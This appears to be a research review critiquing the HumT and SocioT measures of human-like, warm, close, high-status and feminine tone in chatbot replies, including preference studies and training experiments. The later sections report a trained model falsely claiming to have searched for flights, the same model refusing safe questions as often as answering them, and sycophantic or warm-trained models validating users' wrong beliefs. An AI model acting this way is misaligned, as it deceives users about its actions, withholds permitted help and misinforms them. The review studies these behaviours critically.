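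Mohammad's *Words of Warmth* has even more ratings, with about 205,000 for sociability and 299,000 for trust. Hundreds of people, 69% of them living in the United States, rated the words, and each word received about eight ratings for sociability and eleven for trust. Split-half correlations were about 0.95. Single words are easier to rate consistently than posts, which can be sarcastic, and averages are more stable with more raters per item. Ayesh and colleagues report that the collection has since grown to more than 42,000 words and expressions.

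Raters could mark these words as neutral on trust, and 38.6% of the words were classed that way. The share may differ for chatbot replies, but this gives some idea of how many neutral items raters might have to put on one side or the other in a two-way choice.

As it stands, neither resource can validate SocioT, because neither contains ratings of the speaker. W&C-Sent has ratings of the person or group each post is about. One post asks everyone who believes in a god to leave so that the meeting can continue with "the grown ups only". Annotators gave religious people, the target, −3 for sociability and −3 for competence. SocioT would score the voice of the writer, who sounds contemptuous and used to giving orders. A low warmth score would match the target's sociability rating only by coincidence, and a high status score would conflict with the target's competence rating even if it described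 the writer correctly. The speaker and target can also differ in warmth, as in "My poor sister, that landlord lied to her again", where the landlord seems cold and the speaker warm.

*Words of Warmth* rates words by what they bring to mind. A warm sentence can contain words that aren't warm, such as "pain" in "I'm so sorry you're in pain." Mohammad warns against judging a single sentence by its words, and advises making claims about the use of warm words, not about how warm the speakers are. The ratings can still provide a rough check across thousands of replies, since replies with many warm words should have higher SocioT warmth scores on average than replies with few. A moderate correlation between warm word use and SocioT warmth would be reassuring, but a correlation near zero would need explaining.

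Neither resource covers closeness or gender, and their only measure related to status is competence. The procedure behind W&C-Sent is more useful to SocioT than its ratings. A researcher could recruit strangers to rate how warm, close, high in status or feminine the writer sounds in several hundred chatbot replies, keeping W&C-Sent's seven-point scale with a neutral midpoint and its use of sentences with known answers. Five ratings for each of 500 replies would give 2,500 judgements per dimension, compared with 480 in the original study.

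## Whether the four scores measure four things

The students labelled a separate set of texts for each score, so their labels can't show whether the scores measure different things. The warmth score could match the warmth labels, and the status score could match the status labels, even if both scores mostly measured the same feature of the text. The correlations between the scores suggest that this is partly true.

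Cheng and colleagues found that, in chatbot replies, HumT correlates with closeness at 0.87, status at −0.80, femininity at 0.47 and warmth at 0.45. More human-like replies therefore tend to score as closer, lower in status, more feminine and warmer. All four correlations are significant at the 0.001 level, though with 100,000 texts even a correlation of about 0.01 would reach that level.

Cheng and colleagues treat these correlations as a measure of potential harm. In their view, replies that sound both feminine and low in status repeat an old stereotype linking the two, reinforce social hierarchies and marginalize people who have less power. They also conclude that human-like model text reflects the language of women and low-status groups.

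That last conclusion goes further than the method allows, because a high gender score reflects expectations about how women talk, not how they do talk. The correlation of 0.47 also doesn't show how feminine the replies are on average. More human-like replies tend to score as more feminine than the others, but most of them could still score as masculine.

### Chat replies and web text

The four headline figures don't include the correlation between femininity and status, which matters most for the stereotype. It can't be worked out from the others. If HumT has a correlation of 0.47 with femininity and −0.80 with status, the correlation between femininity and status could be anywhere from −0.91 to +0.15.

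Cheng and colleagues report the figures for six datasets. One is C4, a collection of web text, and the other five, including PRISM, contain replies that people or models had compared or rated.

| Pair of scores | Web text (C4) | PRISM | Range across the five reply datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumT and closeness | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| HumT and status | −0.46 | −0.82 | −0.71 to −0.87 |
| HumT and femininity | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.32 to 0.53 |
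| HumT and warmth | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Closeness and status | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.75 to −0.89 |
| Closeness and femininity | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Closeness and warmth | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.37 to 0.62 |
| Femininity and status | −0.25 | −0.53 | −0.37 to −0.54 |
| Femininity and warmth | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.24 to 0.43 |
| Warmth and status | −0.24 | −0.43 | −0.22 to −0.46 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two scores have in common. Closeness and status share 77% of their variation in PRISM chats and 36% in web text. Femininity and status, the pair at the centre of the stereotype, share 28% in PRISM but only 6% in web text.

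In PRISM, HumT, closeness and reversed status are so strongly correlated that they are nearly one score. If one chatbot sounds more human-like, closer and lower in status than another, that is better counted as one finding than three. Warmth is more independent. Its correlation with closeness is almost the same in web text as in PRISM. In UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers rated by GPT-4, all four of warmth's correlations are weaker than in web text.

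### Conversation and exposition

A simpler explanation than the stereotype is that every score partly measures whether a text sounds like conversation, such as "Hello! How can I help you?", or like exposition, such as a definition of Planck's constant. The word counts described earlier fit this explanation, since texts with more pronouns and shorter sentences scored higher on everything except status, where they scored lower.

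Some of the printed examples fit it too. "No, I remember our conversation" is one of the low-status texts, although it flatly contradicts the listener and doesn't sound especially deferential. "I am against gun laws" is one of the high-closeness texts, but people often say such things to strangers. Like the other examples in their groups, both sentences sound like talk. "David has 2 brothers", another high-closeness text, fits less neatly, though it sounds more like a remark about someone the speaker knows than a line from an encyclopedia.

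The published correlations also show roughly how much the four SocioT scores overlap. A principal component analysis finds the single weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation in them. This sum accounts for about 67% of the variation for PRISM and about 53% for web text. If the four scores were unrelated, it would account for 25%.

Cheng and colleagues come close to this explanation when they attribute the stronger correlations in model outputs to the outputs' conversational format. But if every reply were equally chatty, chattiness couldn't explain the differences between replies. Strong correlations are more likely when a dataset mixes chatty replies with expository ones, as chatbot datasets do.

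One of the five reply datasets, Stanford Human Preferences, helps to separate the effect of format from that of authorship. Cheng and colleagues group it with the model outputs, but it consists of Reddit comments written by people. Its correlation between closeness and status is −0.75, nearer to the chatbot datasets than to web text. The pattern therefore seems to accompany question-and-answer writing in general, whether people or models write the answers.

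Another reason for doubt is that the status score predicts the closeness score better than it predicts readers' judgements of status. Status on model outputs was probably the weakest effect in the students' study. If so, and if the labels were evenly split, the status score correlates at about 0.36 with the students' status labels, compared with −0.88 with the closeness score in PRISM. Two-way labels and disagreement among the students both lower the first figure, so the comparison is a little unfair. But a measure of status should still agree more with other measures of status than with a measure of something else, and the gap is large.

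### Holding closeness fixed

If conversational tone links the scores, the other correlations should shrink among texts that are equally conversational. There is no direct measure of conversational tone in the published figures, but the closeness score is a reasonable substitute. A partial correlation estimates how strongly two scores, x and y, are related when a third, z, stays the same:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

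Cheng and colleagues don't report partial correlations. The calculations below are new, and they use the rounded figures for PRISM. For femininity and status, with closeness held fixed, the result is

[−0.53 − 0.54 × (−0.88)] / √[(1 − 0.54²)(1 − 0.88²)] = −0.055 / 0.400 ≈ −0.14

and for HumT and status it is

[−0.82 − 0.88 × (−0.88)] / (1 − 0.88²) = −0.046 / 0.226 ≈ −0.20

Because the inputs have only two decimal places, the true values could be anywhere from −0.11 to −0.16 and from −0.15 to −0.25. The same formula gives the rest of this table.

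| Pair of scores in PRISM | Correlation | With closeness held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| HumT and status | −0.82 | −0.20 |
| HumT and femininity | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| HumT and warmth | 0.43 | −0.09 |
| Femininity and status | −0.53 | −0.14 |
| Femininity and warmth | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Warmth and status | −0.43 | 0.09 |

Most of the link between femininity and low status disappears, and so does nearly all of the link between femininity and human-like tone. The remaining link between femininity and status is small but negative in all six datasets, ranging from −0.08 in web text to −0.22 in LMSys, a collection of conversations from a website where users compare chatbots.

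Closeness is an imperfect measure of conversational tone, so the calculation can't show that the stereotype accounts for the small remainder and tone for everything else. Suppose that tone is the only thing connecting closeness, femininity and status, and that the closeness score has a correlation of 0.95 with it. Texts with the same closeness score would still differ somewhat in tone, and those differences alone would produce a partial correlation of about −0.13. Nearly all of the remainder in PRISM could therefore exist without any stereotype.

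The calculation can also remove too much. Sounding familiar may be part of what makes a speaker sound low in status, since people with authority often keep their distance. Holding closeness fixed would then remove part of the status difference one wanted to measure, and the adjusted difference would be small only for that reason.

The formula also can't show which score explains the others. Holding status fixed instead lowers the correlation between closeness and femininity from 0.54 to about 0.18, so someone could argue by the same reasoning that status explains why close texts sound feminine.

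### How the method could create correlations

Some of the correlation may come from the way SocioT works. For example, warmth and closeness share the word "stranger". But shared phrases can't be the main cause, because closeness and status have no phrase in common and still have one of the strongest correlations in the table, much stronger than the one between warmth and closeness.

HumT and the gender score overlap as well, because both use "He said" and "She said". If GPT-2 assigns a text an unusually high probability after "She said", both scores rise, but if it does so after "He said", HumT rises and the gender score falls. If the program averages logarithms, as the published scores suggest, these two effects should roughly cancel.

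The scoring model is a more serious concern, because all five scores come from GPT-2. If GPT-2 handles numbered lists badly, it may misjudge how well a list fits several of the phrases, which would put errors in several scores at once. A researcher could test this by calculating closeness with GPT-2 and status with an unrelated model. If the correlation in PRISM then fell from −0.88 to −0.50, much of the original figure would have come from shared errors. If it stayed near −0.88, shared errors would be an unlikely explanation.

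Text length could also contribute to the correlations, since all the scores depend on it. Recalculating the correlations among replies with the same number of tokens would show how much it contributes.

### Women's language and powerless language

The correlations may also reflect the way people speak. In *Language and woman's place* (1973), the linguist Robin Lakoff argued that society expects women to express uncertainty, avoid strong feeling and talk in detail about supposedly trivial subjects. Women who talk this way sound unsure of themselves, and Lakoff thought this helped keep them out of power. If she was right, femininity and low status should correlate in any measure that accurately reflects social expectations.

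Lakoff's evidence came mainly from her own speech and that of her acquaintances. In the summer of 1974, a research team recorded more than 150 hours of criminal trials in Durham County, North Carolina. *The Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978) reported that some witnesses often used hedges ("sort of"), hesitations ("um"), polite forms ("sir"), intensifiers ("definitely") and a questioning intonation, which the researchers called the powerless style. Women spoke this way more often than men, but poor and uneducated witnesses were the most likely to do so.

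In *'Women's language' or 'powerless language'?*, O'Barr and Atkins (1980) compared individual witnesses from the courtroom research. Githens (1991) summarizes three pairs of these witnesses in *A Theory of "Powerless Language"*. A 68-year-old housewife and a male ambulance driver used many of the features Lakoff had described. A female doctor and a policeman, both testifying as experts, used few, and the remaining man and woman fell in between. O'Barr and Atkins concluded that the style depended more on social position than on sex.

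This work, which Cheng and colleagues cite, supports the idea that feminine and powerless speech overlap. But it also suggests that a text can sound powerless without coming from a woman, and that a woman with authority can sound powerful, so good status and gender scores should be able to separate the two qualities.

The courtroom examples are also awkward for the status score. A witness asked how long she had waited for an ambulance says "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes" in the powerless style and "Twenty minutes" in the powerful one. Both answers are conversational, and the powerful one is shorter. High-status texts in SocioT tend to be longer, with long sentences and many articles, which sounds more like the authority of a textbook than that of a confident witness.

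Later in the same answer, the powerless witness says she was helping "my friend, Mrs. Davis, you know", while the powerful witness says only "Mrs. Davis". The extra words make her sound less authoritative, but also closer to the listener and to Mrs. Davis. The researchers therefore changed closeness along with power, even though they set out to change only the style of the testimony.

Other linguists have argued that hedges and phrases such as "you know" show consideration for the listener and have little to do with insecurity. Núñez, Williams and colleagues (2026) review this debate in *"Women's Language" in Supreme Court Oral Arguments*. They also counted hedges, polite forms, intensifiers and hesitations in 6,063 US Supreme Court arguments from 1955 to 2024, about 66 million words. They used GPT-4o to identify most speakers' gender from their names. Women used all four features more than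 men, and their overall rate was about 8% higher.

Núñez and colleagues found that the justices used these habits more than the lawyers did, among both men and women. If powerlessness explained the habits, the lawyers should have used them more, because the justices decide the case and can interrupt whenever they like. Núñez and colleagues suggest that preparation may explain the difference, since lawyers rehearse for weeks while justices mostly react to what they have just heard. In the lawyers' opening statements, which they rehearse most thoroughly, hesitations and intensifiers were about half as common as in the arguments as a whole.

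This is evidence from speech of the problem that affects SocioT. When people of any rank talk without a script, they use words that listeners associate with low status. A chatbot reply that imitates spontaneous talk would contain many of these words, so its status score could fall even if no reader thought the speaker sounded subordinate.

The stereotype may still exist and cause harm. Núñez and colleagues cite a law article noting that jurors think women use this style even when they don't. People may make the same assumption about a friendly chatbot and read its informal replies as both feminine and subordinate. The correlations between GPT-2's scores can't establish whether readers react this way.

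### Changing one thing at a time

A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by rewriting texts so that only one dimension changes. To test status, they could write the same instruction in four ways.

| | Lower status | Higher status |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational | "Sorry, I think you save the file first." | "Listen to me, you save the file first." |
| Expository | "Users may kindly wish to save the file first." | "Users are hereby required to save the file first." |

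The two versions in each row have about the same length and the same content, and neither is a question. If the status score measures rank, the right-hand column should score higher in both rows. If it mostly measures whether a text sounds like speech, the bottom row should score higher than the top, with little difference between the columns. If it measures both, the sizes of the two differences would show which matters more. The researcher would need a hundred or more sets like this one, because a single word such as "Listen" might have an effect of its own.

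The researcher would also need readers who don't know the purpose of the study to rate every version for warmth, status, closeness and femininity. Their ratings would show whether each rewrite changed only the quality it was meant to change. For example, the researcher would have to discard a rewrite that made the speaker sound colder as well as higher in status.

Readers should also rate a sample of ordinary chatbot replies on all four dimensions, which the students' study did not include. If readers' ratings of closeness and status correlated at −0.8, the overlap between the scores would mostly reflect an overlap in what people perceive. If the correlation were only −0.3, even after allowing for disagreement between readers, the scores would exaggerate the connection.

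Femininity is the hardest dimension to change alone, because the stereotype consists partly of sounding warm, polite and unsure. Lakoff also thought that adjectives such as "lovely" were typical of women's speech, so it may help to compare "Lovely, the file is saved" with "Right, the file is saved". If readers heard the first speaker as more feminine but equal in rank, and the status score still fell, the score would reflect an association in GPT-2 that those readers don't make. If readers also heard the first speaker as lower in rank, that would be direct evidence for the stereotype that Cheng and colleagues worry about.

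## What the scores have shown about model outputs

Cheng and colleagues ran HumT and SocioT on more than 400,000 texts, most of them chatbot replies. The replies came from models of roughly 2022 to 2024, such as early versions of ChatGPT, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4, so the results describe chatbots that few people still use. The paper reports percentage differences between groups in GPT-2's odds, not in readers' impressions.

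### People, chatbots and web pages

The Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus (HC3) allows a fair comparison because people and ChatGPT answered the same questions. ChatGPT's answers scored 4% lower than the human ones for human-like tone, 6% lower for closeness, 3% lower for warmth and 1% lower for femininity, but 4% higher for status.

Cheng and colleagues treat the HumT result as a sanity check, since a measure of human-like tone should give people higher scores than machines. People did score higher, but the size of the gap seems to depend on the kind of writing. In persuasive texts from Anthropic, where people and models also responded to the same prompts, the models scored only 1% lower for human-like tone, closeness and warmth. Status and gender did not differ significantly. People may write less chattily when they are arguing a case.

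The model replies scored 1% higher for human-like tone than web text from C4. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this tone comes from post-training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, rather than from the web text used in initial training. A 1% difference is weak evidence for that. C4 contains many kinds of web page, while the replies all respond to a prompt, so the two groups differ in format as well as in author. A better test would be to give the same prompts to one model before and after post-training and score both sets of replies.

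The replies also scored 1% higher than web text for status, even though within each dataset the more human-like texts tend to score lower for status. A correlation between two scores within a dataset therefore can't be used to predict how two datasets will differ.

Individual chatbots differed by similarly small amounts. GPT-4 scored 1% lower than Claude 2.1 on human-like tone and closeness, and 1% higher on status. The two did not differ significantly on warmth or gender.

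### Tone and persuasion

Cheng and colleagues also scored replies from a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which a language model tried to talk people out of believing conspiracy theories. They compared conversations after which belief fell by more than 10 points with conversations after which it grew stronger. The model's replies in the successful conversations scored about 1% lower for closeness, warmth and femininity and 1% higher for status. Scores for human-like tone did not differ significantly between the two groups.

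The model was replying to what each person wrote, and nobody assigned its tone at random, so the difference in tone could be a result of who was talking to it. Someone who opens with a friendly, rambling account of a theory may get a friendlier reply than someone who asks for evidence, and may also be harder to persuade. The scores therefore don't establish that a cool, authoritative voice persuades better.

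In Anthropic's collection, however, the human texts implied more warmth and closeness than the models' texts and were, on average, more persuasive. Warm wording therefore doesn't seem to prevent a text from persuading. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's writing has other qualities that make it effective.

### The replies people preferred

In the paper's best-known result, Cheng and colleagues found that the preferred responses in each of the five reply datasets had a lower average HumT than the rejected responses to the same prompts. The table shows the differences for all the scores.

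| Dataset | Source of the preference | HumT | Closeness | Status | Warmth | Femininity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | About 1,500 people in 75 countries | −4% | −6% | +5% | −1% | −1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | −2% | −3% | +2% | 0% | 0% |
| LMSys | Visitors to a chatbot comparison site | −1% | −1% | +1% | 0% | 0% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | −1% | −1% | +1% | 0% | 0% |
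| HH-RLHF | Hired annotators | −1% | −1% | +1% | 0% | 0% |

All of these differences are statistically significant, even those that round to zero, as expected with datasets this large. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, summarised the result as "users prefer less human-like outputs", and the published version added "in many contexts". The qualification is sensible because only three of the five datasets contain people's choices between chatbot replies. UltraFeedback contains a model's ratings, and Stanford Human Preferences consists of comments that people wrote.

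The size of the effect is easier to judge from how often the rejected reply has the higher score. The paper doesn't report this, but a rough estimate is possible. For another model trained in the same project, Cheng and colleagues give a mean HumT of 0.030 with a margin of 0.0023. If that is a 95% confidence interval over the 3,565 test prompts, the scores of single replies have a standard deviation of about

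(0.0023 / 1.96) × √3565 ≈ 0.07

The PRISM gap of 0.04 is then about 0.57 standard deviations. If we draw one rejected and one preferred reply at random, the rejected one has the higher HumT about 66% of the time (Φ(0.57 / √2) ≈ 0.66). For a gap of 0.01, as in LMSys, the figure is about 54%, which is close to chance. Scores in PRISM may vary more than this because its replies come from many models, and a wider spread would lower the 66%. Counting the actual pairs in which the rejected reply scores higher would show how often this happens.

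Topic made some difference. In PRISM, the preferred replies scored 5% lower for human-like tone in conversations about elections, 4% lower for religion, relationships and pop culture, and 3% lower for careers. For greetings, the preferred replies scored 3% higher, but this difference was not statistically significant and may be chance.

Cheng and colleagues note that PRISM contains many conversations about values, and suggest that people especially dislike a human-like tone in those conversations. The results by topic give little support to this explanation for PRISM's larger effect. Replies about pop culture and careers, which mostly don't involve deep principles, showed nearly the same gap as replies about religion. Most of the larger effect probably comes from something else about PRISM, such as its participants or its mix of models.

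The team sorted the LMSys prompts into ten topics. Replies about life advice and creative writing sounded more human than replies about coding or technology, but in every topic the preferred replies scored lower, by about 1%, except in mathematics, where the difference was not significant.

Cheng and colleagues used PRISM's records of each participant's race, gender, age and familiarity with language models to test whether some groups liked warmer chatbots more than others did, and found no significant differences. They don't report estimates for each group, so readers can't tell whether the data rule out moderate differences.

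### Do people dislike the tone or the answer?

Comparing replies to the same prompt rules out the prompt as an explanation, but the two replies in a pair usually came from different models, and one model may have answered better. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked how to make some code asynchronous. The rejected reply, from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, was "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred one, from Claude, listed ways to do it. Other rejected replies asked for clarification, began by reminding the user that the assistant was responsible and honest, or said that the model was 30 years old.

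These replies sound human, but most people would reject them because they are useless or false. If weak models tend to produce more such replies, the preferred replies will have a lower average HumT even if nobody minds a friendly tone.

Length could have a similar effect. Long replies tend to have low HumT scores, and people who vote on chatbot replies tend to prefer long ones. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits go with winning in Chatbot Arena, the comparison site behind LMSys. Traits that voters favoured have scores above zero. Verbosity scored 0.16, structured formatting 0.17 and conciseness −0.09. Using more personal pronouns scored only −0.01. Pronouns are among the strongest features of text with a high HumT score, so a real dislike of human-like tone should have produced a more negative score.

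HumT scores only the first 300 characters of a reply, but the reply's full length can still be related to the score. A 40-character reply may be only a pleasantry, while a 2,000-character reply often begins with a definition or a heading.

Cheng and colleagues offer a related explanation. They think people reject human-like replies partly because pleasantries and filler take up space that could hold information, and they regard this low density as hard to separate from a human-like tone. That is true of the replies in these datasets, but a researcher could separate the two quite easily by adding "Great question!" to one copy of a good answer and asking people which copy they prefer. In the existing datasets, a researcher could compare only pairs of replies that come from the same model, have similar lengths and both answer the question. If the preferred replies still had lower scores, tone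 would be a much better explanation.

### What newer studies say about preference

Later events make it seem less likely that people generally dislike human-like chatbots. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost the rapport they had built with the old model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and then promised a version with more of the personality people had liked. People who complain about losing a chatbot are probably those most attached to it, so this episode shows only that a substantial group wants a human-like tone.

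Controlled studies have mostly examined sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), with mixed results. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, participants slightly disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than usual. They also preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it for a future task.

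Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, varied agreement and tone separately. They showed 804 people a reply about a quarrel that either took the user's side or didn't, in either a human-like or a machine-like style. People rated the replies that took the user's side about 9% higher in quality. The researchers report that the effects of sycophancy held across both styles.

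Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, varied how warm, competent and empathetic chatbots were across more than 2,000 conversations with 115 people. People trusted warmer chatbots more and found them more useful, and the effects were stronger for personal topics such as relationship advice.

These results are compatible with the older ones if how friendly people want a model to be depends on the situation. Someone who needs a line of code may find friendliness annoying but want it when describing a break-up. None of the newer studies reports SocioT scores. Scoring the replies of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to the same prompts would show whether the model people preferred also sounded less human.

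### Training a model to sound less human

Cheng and colleagues used HumT to build DumT, a method for making a model's replies less human-like. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. They used 500 pairs from PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSys in which the preferred reply also had the lower HumT score.

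They also trained a control model in the same way on 500 randomly chosen pairs, ignoring HumT. This control was useful because any training on preferred replies may change a model's tone. The control model's replies had a lower average HumT than the original model's, and DumT's replies had the lowest average of the three. Choosing pairs by HumT therefore accounts for only part of the reduction.

To check that DumT hadn't damaged the model, the team used RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks the better of two answers higher. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

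| RewardBench items | Original model | Control | DumT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Easy chat (AlpacaEval) | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Hard chat (AlpacaEval) | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Mathematics | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Python code | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Dangerous requests | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Safe questions that look dangerous | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

The overall score rose from 0.65 to 0.70, but the control model reached 0.68, so more than half of the improvement came from training on preferred replies of any tone. On easy chat items, DumT scored 0.12, far below chance, which means that it consistently ranked the worse answer higher. Cheng and colleagues explain that the right answers in this part of the benchmark are often the more human-like ones, such as replies that begin "Sure, I can help with that!" But the control model, trained without any selection by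 HumT, also fell, to 0.22, so most of the drop came from the training itself.

Style can also produce improvements that have little to do with ability. In the mathematics items, 94% of the wrong answers contain the word "I" and almost none of the right ones do. A model that learns to avoid "I" will do well on these items without checking any calculations. Cheng and colleagues point this out and argue for benchmarks that separate performance from tone.

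DumT differs from the control in two rows of the table. DumT's ranking of Python code improved, while the control's stayed the same. DumT also became no better than chance on safe questions that only look dangerous, where the right choice is to answer. That would be a serious fault in an assistant, because it suggests the model is as likely to refuse a harmless question as to answer it.

The way the settings were chosen also makes DumT look better. The team tried 15 versions, combining three numbers of training pairs with five minimum gaps in HumT between the replies in a pair, and presented the one with the best RewardBench score. Three versions reached 0.70, but the other 12 scored below the control, and 11 of those scored below the original model. With no minimum gap, increasing the number of pairs from 500 to 1,000 lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.62. A version chosen without looking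 at the benchmark would probably have lost some performance.

People showed no clear preference between DumT's replies and the original model's. Cheng and colleagues had three people compare the two models' replies to each of 500 prompts for which DumT's reply scored at least 0.02 lower. About 30% of the test set met that condition. The majority favoured DumT for 40% of the prompts (about 200) and the original model for 36% (about 180). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. The gap was widest for prompts from PRISM, at 44% to 35%.

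Cheng and colleagues' claim that this study replicates the preference for a less human-like tone is too strong, because the result could easily be chance. Participants also never saw the control model's replies, and DumT had trained on replies that people liked, so it might have done slightly better than the original model for reasons unrelated to tone. A fairer reading is that DumT made replies less human-like without making people like them noticeably less.

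The participants' comments are more informative than the totals. Some liked the original model's friendliness, but one complained of its "bestie vibes". Another objected to a reply that began by expressing sympathy for a death in the family, on the grounds that an AI does not feel sorry. Several praised DumT for being clearer and less wordy.

One of these comments also shows that lowering a reply's HumT score can remove pleasantries but leave deception in place. A user had asked for the cheapest flight from Rome to Vienna. The original model's reply was that it would be happy to help and would use a flight search engine. DumT's reply included "I've searched for the cheapest flights" and a fare. The participant preferred DumT's reply because it was shorter, but Llama 3 can't search for flights by itself, so the claim to have searched was false.

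The team tried two simpler alternatives. When they asked GPT-4o to make text less human-like but still natural, the results were either stilted or barely changed. They also trained models to sound more human, but the average HumT rose only with some settings, and the RewardBench score never exceeded 0.51. Training did make a model seem more human in *HAL* (2026), where participants played a doctor interviewing chatbots as patients. They judged a Qwen model trained for human-likeness to be more human-like than both its original version and GPT-4o-mini, but they did not judge which chatbot they would rather use.

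### Training models to sound warmer

The most prominent use of SocioT so far is in a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, published in *Nature* in April 2026. They tested whether making a chatbot warmer also makes it less accurate. They trained five models (two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o) on 3,667 replies that GPT-4o had rewritten, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged.

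The team used SocioT's warmth score to choose among saved copies of each model, not to guide the training. They saved copies at several stages of training, had them answer 1,500 new prompts, and scored the replies. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they used the copies from the end of the second pass. Having human raters score thousands of replies from dozens of copies would have been very expensive.

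Ibrahim and colleagues call the method's hundred runs bootstrap sampling, which normally means drawing repeated random samples from the same data to estimate uncertainty. They don't explain what the program resamples when it scores a single text. The *Nature* version of the study still lists "My friend said" among the warm phrases.

The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. The average increase was 7.43 points, though the abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the more difficult conditions. In the team's summary, a warm model's answer to whether coughing can stop a heart attack treats the idea as interesting,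 while most models' answers call it a hoax.

Warm models had higher error rates than the originals, and the gap widened to 11.9 percentage points when the user's message expressed sadness. It widened to 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London".

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on one of them. The team also trained three models on replies rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and they made significantly fewer errors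 than the warm models in 79% of conditions.

The first version of the study, from July 2025, had only two cold models and gave that share as around 90%. Otherwise the main results barely changed between versions.

This is good evidence that the warm training caused the errors, but it is less clear that a warm tone did. The instructions to GPT-4o called for friendly, informal language, but also for reassurance and for "acknowledging and validating their feelings". A model that learns to validate feelings may go on to validate beliefs, even in flat, formal prose. SocioT's warmth score would probably rise with either friendlier language or more validation, so researchers can't use it to separate the two. They could instead train one model on friendly wording without reassurance and another on reassurance in plain wording, and compare the models' errors.

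The saved copies could also be used to test whether tone itself matters. If it does, errors should rise with the warmth score as training proceeds. The published results compare only the start of training with the end of the second pass, and they give warmth on a scale from 0 to 1 that can't be compared with the scores in PRISM. They therefore don't show how many extra errors to expect from a chatbot that scores, for example, 0.05 higher than another.

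### Advice about quarrels

Ayad and Mitra provide the most recent scores for unmodified chatbots, though the four models they tested date from 2024 and 2025. In their simulated quarrels, GPT-4.1 Mini scored highest for human-like tone, closeness and warmth, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest, and the two sizes of Llama 3 fell in between.

Other measures of human-likeness in the same study put the models in a different order. Gemini used first-person pronouns in 84% of its replies, compared with 12% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Gemini was also the only model that gave an explicit verdict on who was in the wrong in most of its replies (65%). GPT-4.1 Mini had the smallest share of replies with many words about thoughts and feelings, at 18%, compared with 68% for the larger Llama.

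The result for pronouns is surprising, because "I" is one of the words most typical of text with a high HumT score. One explanation is that HumT scores only the opening of a reply. GPT-4.1 Mini may open with a sentence like "It sounds like your feelings are completely valid", which is intimate but has no "I", while Gemini's first-person remarks may come later. Counting the pronouns in only the first 300 characters of each reply would test this.

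The disagreement matters to anyone choosing the less human-like chatbot. Gemini is less human-like by tone, but a user might well find a chatbot that calls itself "I" and says "you were not in the wrong" more human than one that offers sympathy and declines to judge. Ayad and Mitra also point out that HumT and SocioT assume a human style is friendly and intimate, so the scores may miss people who are rude or cold. A chatbot that snapped at its users could sound very human and still score low for warmth.

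Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, introduced AnthroBench, which covers more than SocioT. It tracks 14 kinds of human-like behaviour over whole simulated conversations, and they checked it in an interactive study with 1,101 people. AnthroBench can detect when a chatbot becomes more intimate as a conversation goes on, which SocioT would miss if a researcher scored only the first reply. SocioT is much simpler to run and can score existing texts, such as the conversations in PRISM.

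## What language models infer about the people they read

SocioT can score a user's messages as easily as a chatbot's replies, but a high closeness score for a message only reflects GPT-2's predictions about who says such things. It doesn't show whether the chatbot that receives the message will treat the user as a friend.

A low status score for a reply doesn't show that the chatbot has any view of its own rank. It may produce deferential sentences simply because its developers rewarded them.

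Researchers have to infer what a model attributes to a person from indirect evidence, such as the words it predicts about that person, its internal activity or changes in its answers.

### The same tweet in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) introduced matched guise probing, the method most similar to SocioT. Matched guise probing adapts a sociolinguistics experiment in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge what the speakers are like.

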